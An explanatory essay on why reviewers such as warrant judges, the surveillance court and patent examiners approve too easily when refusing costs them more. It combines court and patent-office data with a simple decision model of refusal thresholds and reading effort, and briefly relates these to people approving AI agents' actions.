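# Why reviewers approve too easily when refusing costs them more than approving

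## What makes a review a rubber stamp

Many decisions need a second person's agreement before they go ahead. A judge signs a warrant before the police search a house, a patent examiner allows a claim, an auditor signs off a company's accounts, and a safety team may have to clear an AI model before its developer releases it. People call such a review a rubber stamp when they suspect it would approve anything. Laziness and corruption can both produce a rubber stamp, but a more ordinary cause is that refusing often means extra work, an argument or lost income for the reviewer, while approving has almost no drawbacks for them. Search warrants are a good place to begin because Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, how long a judge takes over each one.

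In the United States, a police officer who wants a search warrant writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. A judge then decides whether those facts amount to probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The person whose house or phone the officer wants to search takes no part and usually doesn't know about the application. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 Utah officers filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates decided them. The system recorded when the officer submitted each affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when the judge ruled, so the researchers could separate time under review from time in the queue.

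The judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew. If withdrawals count as failures, the figures are 89.9% and 97%. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less.

The requester is the person, team, firm or AI agent that wants approval, and the reviewer is the person or body whose approval the requester needs, or formally seeks, before something goes ahead. For a warrant, the requester is the police officer and the reviewer is the judge. Approving something that should have been stopped is a false approval, and refusing something that should have gone ahead is a false refusal. A rubber stamp is a review whose outcome would hardly change if the thing under review were bad.

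Approving a warrant is an error when the affidavit does not meet the standard of probable cause. A search that finds nothing does not by itself show that the approval was false. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 how much certainty probable cause requires, the average answer was about 45%, with replies ranging from 10% to 90%. A judge who faithfully applies a 45% standard will sign many warrants that turn up nothing.

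### Why a 98% approval rate proves little

Suppose officers in one county submit 1,000 applications, of which 20 are bad, and the judge refuses only those 20. In the next county, 200 of the 1,000 are bad, and the judge refuses only 20 of those. Both judges approve 98%, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made 180 false approvals. The counties differ in their base rate, the share of submitted items that are bad, and nobody can work that out from the approval rate alone.

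The base rate of bad requests is probably low when reviewers do their job. An officer who expects a judge to read the affidavit closely has little to gain from filing a hopeless one, and over time officers learn what judges accept. De Figueiredo and colleagues grant that this may explain much of their result. Most of a review's effect can therefore come from discouraging bad requests before they are filed, which the count of refusals doesn't measure.

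The final approval rate also hides corrections. About 7% of the Utah warrants were approved only after being denied or withdrawn and then resubmitted, and all of those count as approvals in the 98%. The effect is larger at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on the US government's requests to conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp* reports that the court denied 11 of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. Commentators have almost always taken this figure as proof that the court fails to do its job. But in a letter reported by Lawfare, the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that 24.4% of submissions over three months of 2013 underwent substantive changes after the court inquired or acted. Ordinary criminal courts, which few people accuse of being rubber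 stamps, refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, by a count that Lawfare took from a footnote in one of Walton's letters. The changes show that the 99.97% rate doesn't measure how closely the surveillance court examined requests, though they don't prove that it caught what it should have. The same caution applies to the approval rates of people who supervise AI agents.

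### What reading times add

Learning whether a review would catch a bad item requires looking at how the reviewing is done. In the Utah study, the length of each approved affidavit had almost no relationship to the time the judge spent on it. The correlation was 0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo took this as a sign of "perfunctory reading".

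That correlation may understate the link between an application's length and the time a judge spent on it. A few applications stayed open for many hours, presumably while the judge did something else, and such outliers pull a correlation towards zero. Once the authors controlled for the judge's background, the district, the time of day and the type of warrant, each extra 600 words went with about one more minute of review. Six hundred words a minute is still fast. It is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word, while the average adult reads nonfiction at 238 words a minute.

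Typical lengths and times give a more mixed picture than the headline does. The median approved affidavit ran to 979 words, which would take that average adult about four minutes to read, and the median approval took two minutes and fifty seconds. Judges probably read legal text faster than most people. Judges and academics also told the authors that a judge need not read the whole affidavit to decide on probable cause. If judges skip the standard wording and the officer's list of qualifications, they are left mainly with the facts, which had a median length of 465 words, or about two minutes at ordinary speed. So a three-minute review can be long enough to read the facts properly. Routine paperwork explains little of the speed. Warrants for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers are short and repetitive, but leaving them out raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

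The fastest reviews are much harder to defend. After excluding the drunk-driving warrants and the resubmissions, 1,863 warrants remained that judges had approved within sixty seconds. Their median length was 1,008 words, about the same as for approved warrants in general. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time entry without knocking, based on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words dense with facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named neither an owner nor a place, so that, read literally, it let the police seize anybody's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

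The authors found those two in a random sample of 40 from the fast group. They also read 231 approved warrants drawn at random from the whole set. Most looked justified, but several had very little support. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and got permission to take DNA from two people, though the affidavit never connected the DNA to the gun. This is the most direct evidence of false approvals in the study, but the authors do not estimate an error rate from it, and it depends on their own interpretation of a flexible legal standard.

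Differences between judges support the same conclusion. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application back until a more favourable judge comes on shift. If many officers do this with their weaker applications, the lenient judges approved more even though their applications were weaker, and judges differ in strictness by more than the approval rates suggest.

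De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that Utah's judges do not purely rubber-stamp applications, since they refuse some and differ from one another, but that they move too fast to catch anything subtle. Máximo Langer, reviewing the study for Jotwell in December 2025, found this concern persuasive even without a baseline for how long a review should take. Members of the Utah judiciary have questioned the conclusions (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). On the definition above, the system as a whole is not a rubber stamp, but the label may well fit the handful of judges whose median review lasts about a minute.

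### What a yes and a no cost the judge

A judge who signs a bad warrant usually faces no consequences, while the person whose home is searched bears the harm. The judges whom the authors interviewed described no routine by which a court tells them whether a search found what the officer was looking for. A defendant can ask the trial court to suppress (exclude) the evidence, but this seldom succeeds. The authors cite a 1983 study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which defendants made such motions over physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and won them in 0.69%. These are shares of all cases, not of cases with a bad warrant, so they indicate how rarely a judge would hear of a mistake but don't measure how often judges make one. Even when a court later finds a warrant invalid, it may admit the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Judges also have immunity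 from damages, and Utah's voters almost always retain them.

A refusal burdens the judge more than an approval does, even when it is plainly right. In Utah, a judge must give a reason to deny an application, whereas the system fills in most of an approval in advance. After a denial, the officer may revise the affidavit and send it back for another reading. The judge will also meet the same officer again, perhaps that week, and has some interest in keeping relations friendly. Judges often review these applications during on-call shifts that also bring arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, some of them late at night. The refusal cost is the total personal burden that a refusal places on the reviewer, whether or not the refusal is right. It tends to raise the reviewer's refusal threshold, which is how strong the evidence of harm must be before the reviewer says no.

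One sign of this asymmetry in the records is that the median denial took six minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as the median approval. If judges were only checking a list of legal requirements, denials should be faster, because a judge could refuse at the first missing element but would have to read the whole application to approve it. The authors infer that judges open an application expecting to sign it and slow down when something looks wrong. But the recorded time includes writing the reason for denial, and nobody knows how the extra four minutes divide between reading, doubting and typing.

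De Figueiredo and colleagues base their argument for these pressures on interviews, earlier research and the structure of the job. They do not measure the pressures or compare judges under strong pressure to approve with judges under less. They also could not obtain the texts of denied applications, which the state does not keep for long, so they could not check whether the denied affidavits were longer, more complicated or worse than the approved ones. Some groups in Utah have nonetheless proposed requiring judges to explain in writing why they approved a warrant, which would make approving take some work too (Salt Lake Tribune, 2019).

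### Other reasons for an easy yes

Reviewers also approve too easily, or seem to, for reasons unrelated to the effort or repercussions of refusing. Making refusal easier or safer won't help if a reviewer has stopped paying attention. One way to test whether effort or repercussions deter refusals is to let reviewers refuse similar applications with one click, without giving a reason and without the requester learning who refused. If refusals rise, these deterrents were holding them down; if not, some other explanation is needed.

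The usual explanation for easy approval is regulatory capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of the people they review. A captured reviewer wants to approve, while a reviewer who finds refusing harder simply takes the easier option. Submitting the same file under the name of a requester to whom the reviewer has no attachment would reveal capture, because a captured reviewer would become stricter, even where refusing is no harder than approving. In Utah, judges who had been prosecutors were less likely to approve than other judges, with odds about 0.7 times as high. This counts against the simplest version of the capture explanation, in which former prosecutors side with the police, but it doesn't rule out capture, because former prosecutors may differ from other judges in other ways.

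Some reviewers rely on a machine's recommendation instead of the evidence, a habit psychologists call automation bias. One can test for this by reversing the recommendation without changing the file. If the decision changes too, the reviewer was trusting the machine. Utah's judges had no machine advising them, but people can defer to a human source in much the same way. A 1979 report on Virginia's courts records that some judges believed the police know the facts best, so a magistrate should generally issue the warrant.

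Habituation is the dulling of attention through repetition. A reviewer who has seen four hundred similar forms may no longer notice what is odd about the next one. A test for this would give the same flawed form to some reviewers early in a shift and to others late in it, since habituated reviewers miss more as the shift goes on. Faster reviews alone are not enough to show habituation. In Utah, each additional year of experience as a judge was associated with reviews about 13 seconds shorter, which the researchers note could reflect growing skill as easily as growing inattention.

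Finally, the reviewer may say yes because the applications are good. Honest agreement looks the same as a rubber stamp until a bad application arrives. A seeded test item, meaning a known bad item slipped into the queue to measure how often reviewers catch it, reveals the difference because an honest reviewer refuses it. The Utah study included no such test, which is the main reason its 98% remains open to argument.

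When reviewers approve too easily because refusing is harder for them, the reason tends to be one of three arrangements. The reviewer may have to justify a refusal but not an approval, as in Utah. The reviewer may be working against a deadline or living on fees from the party under review, so that refusing delays a launch or loses a client. (Utah's judges don't have this second problem, since a strict judge whom officers avoid just has less night work.) Or the reviewer may be allowed to object but unable to stop the project, so that an objection causes as much conflict as a refusal and the project goes ahead anyway.

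## How unequal costs change the decision and the effort put into it

All three arrangements raise the reviewer's cost of refusing, and a small model shows how much that can matter. In the model, a reviewer who wants to keep their own costs down must approve or refuse a single item, which is either harmful or harmless. After seeing the evidence, the reviewer believes the item is harmful with probability p.

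Approving a harmful item costs the reviewer *a*, the chance of being blamed multiplied by the penalty if they are. For example, if the penalty is 40 and the chance of blame is one in ten, *a* is 4. Refusing a harmless item costs them *b*, which might be the embarrassment of being overruled by a superior. Every refusal, right or wrong, also costs them *c*, the refusal cost from the previous section. Approving a harmless item costs nothing.

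### The refusal threshold

On average, approving costs the reviewer pa. Refusing costs c for certain, plus b if the item turns out to be harmless, which comes to c + (1 − p)b. Refusing is the cheaper choice when pa is larger than c + (1 − p)b. Rearranging this gives the rule that the reviewer refuses when

p > (b + c)/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, now expressed as a probability of harm.

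Suppose an institution loses 99 from a false approval and 1 from a false refusal. It does best if the reviewer refuses whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. But the reviewer personally loses 4 from a false approval and 1 from a false refusal, plus an extra loss c from any refusal, right or wrong. The reviewer therefore refuses only above (1 + c)/(4 + 1), which is 20% when c = 0, 60% when c = 2 and 100% when c = 4. When c = 4, no evidence is enough to make refusing the better choice for the reviewer, because approving is no worse for them even if harm is certain.

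The jump from 1% to 20% comes from the reviewer's own stakes, in which a false approval is only four times as bad as a false refusal, while for the institution it is 99 times as bad. The refusal cost accounts only for the rise above 20%. If an item has a 30% chance of being harmful, the reviewer refuses it when c = 0 but approves it when c = 2, even though the institution's average loss is 29.7 from approving it and 0.7 from refusing it.

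Penalties for wrong refusals also raise the threshold, but however large b becomes, a reviewer with c = 0 will still refuse an item they are sure is harmful, because b applies only when a refusal is wrong. A cost that also falls on correct refusals can make a reviewer approve an item they know is harmful.

How large c must be to rule out refusing depends on a, which can be small even when the official penalty is severe. If the chance of blame in the example falls from one in ten to one in twenty, a drops from 4 to 2, and a refusal cost of 2 is then enough to rule out refusing. Utah's judges are probably in a similar position. They seldom hear how a search turned out, so their a may be low enough for a modest amount of bother to matter.

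The formula is a special case of one that Elkan (2001) gives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for computer programs that sort items into classes. Elkan starts from a table of what each answer costs in each situation, and says that in a reasonable table a wrong answer always costs more than the right one. Once c reaches a, the reviewer's table breaks that condition, because correctly refusing a harmful item costs at least as much as wrongly approving it. The best policy is then to give the same answer every time. Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decisions, so only the proportions between costs matter.

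A low threshold for refusing can be reasonable when wrongly approving is much more costly than wrongly refusing. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20, through the customer's annoyance, if the payment is legitimate. Approving earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%, even though most of the $1,000 payments it refuses near that threshold will be legitimate.

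### Whether to read at all

The formula assumes the reviewer knows p, but the reviewer usually has to read the file to learn it, and reading takes time. Before reading it, the reviewer knows only the base rate, q. Suppose reading costs k and always reveals whether the item is harmful.

If q is below the refusal threshold, the reviewer would approve an unread item, at an average cost of qa. Reading lets them refuse the harmful items and pay c on those instead of a. The gain from reading is therefore

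q(a − c) − k.

Suppose one item in twenty is harmful, so q = 0.05, and the effort of reading is k = 0.15, with a still at 4. When c = 0, reading reduces the reviewer's expected loss by 0.20, which is more than k. When c = 2, the reduction is only 0.10, so the reviewer approves without reading. The break-even point is c = 1, well below the level at which the reviewer would never refuse. The refusal threshold there is still only 40%, so a reviewer who happened to hear that an item had a 50% chance of harm would refuse it, but they have no reason to go and find out.

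If the reviewer approves everything unread because the effort of reading slightly outweighs its benefit to them, the institution loses an average of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, per item.

When q is above the threshold, the reviewer would refuse an unread item, at an average cost of c + (1 − q)b. Reading lets them approve the harmless ones and avoid both b and c on those, so the gain is

(1 − q)(b + c) − k.

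Here a higher refusal cost makes reading more attractive. The table below shows both cases, keeping a = 4, b = 1 and k = 0.15. A negative figure means the reviewer is better off not reading.

| Refusal cost (c) | Refusal threshold | Gain from reading if 5% of items are harmful | Gain from reading if 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 40% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 50% | −0.025 | 1.10 |
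| 2 | 60% | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 80% | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 100% | −0.15 | −0.15 |

When half the items are harmful, the gain rises with c until c = 1.5, where the reviewer is indifferent between approving and refusing an unread item. Above 1.5, the reviewer would approve unread items, and the gain falls as c increases.

Doctors face much the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a model that goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor neither tests nor treats when disease is very unlikely, treats without testing when it is very likely, and tests in between. Similarly, reading is worthwhile for a reviewer when the probability that an item is bad lies between k/(a − c) and 1 − k/(b + c). This range is 3.75% to 85% when the refusal cost c is 0, and 7.5% to 95% when c is 2. A refusal cost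 shifts the whole range upwards, so reading is no longer worthwhile for queues in which bad items are rare.

Many real queues are like this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of real targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. At 0.5%, the reviewer in the example wouldn't read even with c = 0, because a would have to exceed 30 to justify the effort. The same calculation applies to someone approving an AI agent's actions one prompt at a time.

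### Stephenson's result on costs and expertise

Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, had already proved a general version of this pattern in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007). He models a government agency considering a new regulation, such as a ban on asbestos. The agency doesn't know the regulation's net benefit, but it can pay for research, and the more it spends, the more likely it is to find out. A court or legislature can make adopting the regulation more expensive, for instance by requiring a long written record. Stephenson calls the expense of adopting the regulation the enactment cost.

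The effect of a higher enactment cost on research depends on what the agency would do if it learned nothing. An agency that would leave things as they are does less research, while one that would adopt the regulation does more. Information is useful to the agency only if it might change the decision, so research is most valuable when the agency is indifferent between the two options. A cost therefore encourages research if it moves the agency closer to indifference and discourages research if it moves the agency further away.

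In an example from Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), an agency is considering a pollution rule that it thinks would cost 40 and whose benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An uninformed agency would adopt the rule, since the average benefit is 50. Learning the true benefit first would be worth 8 to the agency. If the legislature adds an enactment cost of 10, an uninformed agency is indifferent between adopting the rule and rejecting it, and learning the true benefit is worth 12.5. That value falls to 8 at an enactment cost of 20 and to 4.5 at 30.

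A reviewer's refusal corresponds to an agency's adoption of a regulation in Stephenson's model. A higher refusal cost weakens the incentive to read when bad items are rare enough that an uninformed reviewer would approve, and strengthens it when they are common enough that an uninformed reviewer would refuse. The size of the effect depends on the same thing in both models. In Stephenson's proof, the effect of a small rise in the enactment cost on an agency that would otherwise do nothing is proportional to the chance that an informed agency would act. In the reviewer's model, for a reviewer who would otherwise approve, each unit of the refusal cost c reduces the gain from reading by q, the chance that an informed reviewer would refuse. For a reviewer who would otherwise refuse, each unit increases the gain by 1 − q, and Stephenson's proof has the matching term.

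Changing the cost of an option therefore alters both the standard the decision-maker applies and the effort they put into finding out, and Stephenson shows that the best setting for one is usually wrong for the other. Take the reviewer with a = 4 and b = 1. The institution would have to reward every refusal with 0.95, making c = −0.95, to bring their threshold down from 20% to its own 1%. (A charge of the same size on approvals would work equally well, since only the difference matters.) But with 5% of items harmful, that reviewer would then refuse everything unread, because reading would save them less than 0.05 and cost 0.15. They read only while c lies between about −0.84 and 1, and the incentive to read is strongest at −0.75.

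Stephenson's result is a theorem about a simplified agency, and he offers little evidence that real agencies behave this way. The closest example in his 2011 article is American car safety. Citing a book by Mashaw and Harfst, he suggests that courts demanded increasingly rigorous evidence for design standards until the Department of Transportation largely gave up on standards and turned to recalling unsafe models. That fits the theory, but the department could have had other reasons for the change.

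The theorem also assumes that the enactment cost doesn't depend on how much the agency knows. This is doubtful for reviewers, because someone who has read the file carefully can write a refusal more quickly and defend it better on appeal. Reading therefore lowers c, which offsets some of the effort it takes. Stephenson expects expertise to be higher when knowledge reduces the cost in this way. A requirement to give reasons may therefore discourage reading less than an equally burdensome nuisance, such as an angry phone call that comes however good the reasons are.

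### Suspicion and the cut-off

A reviewer who approves a harmful item may have missed the problem, or may have seen it and decided it didn't justify a refusal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes these two cases. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, combine it with the economic theory of choice, reasoning that many real decisions involve both unclear evidence and uncertain payoffs.

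Suppose the reviewer gives every item a suspicion score. Harmful items score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so a harmless item sometimes scores higher than a harmful one. The reviewer refuses everything above a cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. False approvals are misses, and false refusals are false alarms. Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell the groups apart, and it is higher when their scores overlap less.

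The refusal threshold determines where the criterion goes. The reviewer refuses when an item's score is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful item as from a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − q)/q) × ((b + c)/(a − c)).

With 5% of items harmful, β is 4.75 when c = 0 and 28.5 when c = 2, and it grows without limit as c approaches a. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the two averages are two standard deviations apart, the reviewer with c = 0 catches 59% of harmful items, while an equally perceptive reviewer with c = 2 catches only 25%. The overall approval rate rises from 93.5% to 98.4%, which few people would notice. The institution, with its 1% threshold, would want a criterion that caught 97% of harmful items, even though it would also stop 43% of the harmless ones.

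Reading less reduces a reviewer's sensitivity, because good and bad items then look more alike. In principle, comparing false approvals with false refusals can distinguish this from a moved criterion. A reviewer whose criterion has moved makes more false approvals but fewer false refusals. If false approvals go up and false refusals don't come down, the reviewer has become worse at telling good items from bad.

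Experiments on visual search show something similar when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people found a smaller share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets appeared in about 2% of trials instead of 50%, which indicates a shift in the criterion. They also searched less, answering "absent" sooner and looking at fewer objects. In one artificial baggage task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets people missed. The model predicts both the shift in criterion and the reduced searching, since a lower q raises β and reduces the gain from looking. But nobody in these experiments had to justify a refusal or argue with a requester, so the results support the model's predictions about the base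 rate, not those about c. Part of the effect may also be habit, as people get used to pressing the same key.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, however, frequency had the stronger effect. If the same holds for people reviewing files, evening out the costs of approving and refusing should help, but less than the formula suggests where bad items are very rare.

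### How far the assumptions hold

The model's reviewer cares only about blame and bother, but most real reviewers also take some pride in their work. A reviewer who would feel bad about letting harm through, even if nobody found out, has a cost on top of a. If that cost is 2, then at c = 2 the threshold falls from 60% to 43%, and reading saves 0.20 on average at a base rate of 5%, just as it did when refusing was free. In a 2011 article, Stephenson likewise expects officials who care intensely about outcomes to do more research. So a high c doesn't by itself prove that a reviewer has stopped reading, because pride can offset the cost of refusing.

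Real inspections also miss things, which makes the problem worse. If reading catches a share s of harmful items and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a reviewer who would otherwise approve gains

qs(a − c) − (1 − q)f(b + c) − k.

The refusal cost now counts twice, because it reduces the value of each correct catch and increases the loss from each false alarm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. If the reviewer in the example misses 30% of harmful items and raises no false alarms, reading saves only 0.14 even with no refusal cost (c = 0). That is slightly less than the cost of reading, so an inspection that was worth doing when it was perfect no longer is.

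Reviewers can read part of a file, and effort in Stephenson's model varies by degrees. As the cost of refusing rose, reviewers would therefore read gradually more hastily, which is harder to spot than files nobody opened.

Reviewers have to guess the values of a, c and q, and their guesses are likely to be wrong in systematic ways. Lynn and colleagues describe a well-known psychological finding that people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. A reviewer who exaggerates a slim chance of scandal will be stricter than the formula implies, but one who has approved thousands of items and never heard back may come to treat that chance as zero. The reviewer feels the cost of refusing, however, every time they refuse. Because these guesses are unreliable, the exact thresholds in the examples mean little, but the direction of each effect doesn't depend on them. A higher c makes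 refusal less likely even if the reviewer guesses a badly.

The assumption most likely to fail over time is that q stays constant. If requesters learn that a reviewer hardly reads, they have less reason to hold back bad items or fix them before submitting, so q rises and reading becomes worthwhile again. If both sides adjust freely, q should settle around k/(a − c), the level above which reviewers start reading, and they should read just often enough to deter bad requests. In the example, this level is 3.75% when c = 0, 7.5% when c = 2 and 15% when c = 3. In the long run, a refusal cost may leave reviewers doing some reading, but with a larger share of bad items in the queue.

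That correction works only if reviewers notice that the items have become worse. A reviewer who approves without reading and never hears about the results can't notice, so the share of bad items can keep rising until something goes wrong in public.

The evidence that requesters behave this way is indirect. Utah's officers sometimes wait for a more favourable judge, but that doesn't show that they write worse affidavits for one. Stephenson argued in a 2007 article that having to apply for a warrant burdens the police even if the magistrate barely looks at the application, and that this discourages searches they already consider low in value. A review that catches almost nothing can therefore still keep q down, provided the paperwork is a burden to the requester.

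Paperwork has mixed effects on officers' preparation, for the same reason that the burden of refusing has mixed effects on reviewers' reading. When applying becomes harder, officers who would search anyway investigate more beforehand, because they are less sure that the search is worth the trouble. Officers who would search only if they found something definite investigate less, because even a good lead is now worth less to them.

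## Having to justify a refusal but not an approval

A Utah judge must type a reason to deny a warrant but not to grant one. Requirements like this can discourage refusals in two ways, which people often confuse. Writing reasons makes refusing more work. Such requirements can also affect the burden of proof, which is the written or unwritten rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

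The labour of justifying a refusal and the burden of proof can each exist without the other. A council that may reject a building on reasonable suspicion, but must write ten pages to do so, faces only the labour. A safety officer who can stop a test with one word, but only if certain that it is dangerous, faces only the burden of proof. An assistant to do the typing would help the council but not the officer, who has to stay silent about a 30% chance of disaster. In the model, labour raises the threshold at which the reviewer prefers to refuse, whereas a burden of proof is a threshold imposed on the reviewer.

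### Laws that ask for reasons when the answer is no

Under section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written request must promptly say so. It must also briefly state its grounds, unless the denial explains itself or affirms an earlier one. The section doesn't require a statement of grounds when the agency grants a request, though other laws sometimes do.

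Under section 332(c)(7) of title 47 of the US Code, a state or local government that refuses permission for a mobile-phone mast must do so in writing and support the decision with substantial evidence in a written record. The company then has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly. In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the locality must also give its reasons, though it may put them in a separate document released at essentially the same time as the denial. A council that approves the mast has none of these duties under the section. The duties add a good deal of work to a refusal, but the burden of proof is fairly light. "Substantial evidence" means only enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is less than showing that the council is probably right.

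Requiring officials to give reasons for a refusal protects applicants from arbitrary power. Without those reasons, neither the applicant nor a court can tell whether the official misread the file, applied the wrong law or disliked the applicant. The requirement also prevents officials from refusing without a reason. It is natural to require reasons only for refusals, since refused applicants are likely to complain and successful ones seldom want to know why they succeeded. But a wrong approval, such as a bad warrant, usually hurts someone who took no part in the decision.

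US patent law gives the examiner both the burden of proof and the work of justifying a refusal. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and the invention has to be new and not obvious. Section 102 of title 35 says that a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of its listed exceptions applies. An examiner who can't find grounds for refusing and explain them to the applicant must therefore grant the patent, however doubtful the invention looks.

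### What patent examiners did with less time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied how having to justify refusals but not approvals affects examiners who are short of time. They followed about 9,000 examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

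An examiner reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications) and then writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting each claim. To reject a claim as not new, the examiner needs only one earlier document that covers the whole invention. Rejecting it as obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner has to start from a document that covers part of the invention, add others, and show that the combination would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Approval needs essentially no justification. Frakes and Wasserman point out that even a vague, weak rejection takes longer to write than a notice of allowance, and that it invites a reply the examiner must then deal with. The average examiner spends 19 hours on an application, including the search, the writing, any argument with the applicant and often an interview with the applicant's attorney.

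Each promotion up the federal pay scale cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half the time of one at GS-7. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a newly promoted examiner should see the same kind of application as before. This let Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner's decisions at different grades. The table gives the hours per application for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, with the rise in the share of applications granted.

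| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | The same, separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
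| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Across the whole sample, examiners granted 68% of applications. Halving the time thus went with a grant rate between 10 and 19 points higher, a relative increase of 15% to 28%. (The 2014 working paper by Frakes and Wasserman put the range at 9 to 19 points and judged quality by whether owners renewed their patents and later patents cited them, which may be why summaries of the research disagree.)

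The other changes are consistent with examiners being short of time. Obviousness accounted for about 45% of rejections on average, and its share fell by about five percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Rejections that take less work levelled out instead of falling. Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they issued, the share of prior art cited by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by about five percentage points, from an average of 55%. This evidence is weaker because it covers only successful applications, and because the fall shrinks to two points after controlling for years of experience.

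To test whether the extra patents were worse, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply broadly similar standards and spend more on each application. Both foreign offices accepted 44% of these inventions, but the rate was seven percentage points lower for patents that examiners had granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

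The seven-point difference understates how much worse the extra patents did, because it is an average over all the patents, most of which an unhurried examiner would have granted too. If a fifth of the GS-14 patents were extra ones, and the rest were as good as those from GS-7, the extra ones must have succeeded abroad about 35 points less often to lower the average by seven. The fifth is only an illustration, since the true share among patents also filed abroad is unknown. A foreign refusal also doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. The paper's claim is only that the additional patents were more questionable than usual.

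### Other explanations for the extra grants

The last two promotions in the table change an examiner's timetable and also let the examiner sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. Examiners might simply have become careless once nobody was checking, though the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't bring that power. Supervisors may informally relax their checks at those stages too, but Frakes and Wasserman reply that carelessness should have reduced every kind of rejection, not mainly the kind that takes longest.

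The timing also counts against a gradual loss of rigour. Grant rates jumped at each promotion, then declined among examiners who stayed at the same grade long enough. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners had a grant rate more than five points lower than when they reached that grade. They seem to have learned to prepare rejections faster, until the next promotion cut their time again. The examiners promoted fastest were also stricter than those promoted more slowly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the office had been promoting people for being generous.

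The study can't separate the effect of labour from that of the burden of proof. A hurried examiner may find a fatal document but lack the hours to write it up, or may never find it, in which case the law requires a grant. Either way, the office issues an extra patent. The study's argument for a tilt towards granting is that refusing takes more work and the applicant has the benefit of the doubt. If both answers took equal work and neither side had the benefit of the doubt, one would expect a shortage of time to cause mistakes in both directions. The study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group of examiners who had to justify approvals.

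Another result relates more closely to the extra work of refusing. An American patent applicant can refile after a rejection as many times as they like, so the office can never end a determined applicant's case by refusing it. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a policy brief on Frakes and Wasserman's proposals, reports that as the backlog grew, grant rates rose in fields where applicants often refile, such as information and communication technology, relative to fields where they seldom do. A refusal creates more future work in the first group, which is the difference that should matter under the model. But the fields differ in other ways, and this result concerns the office's overall behaviour more than the choices of individual examiners.

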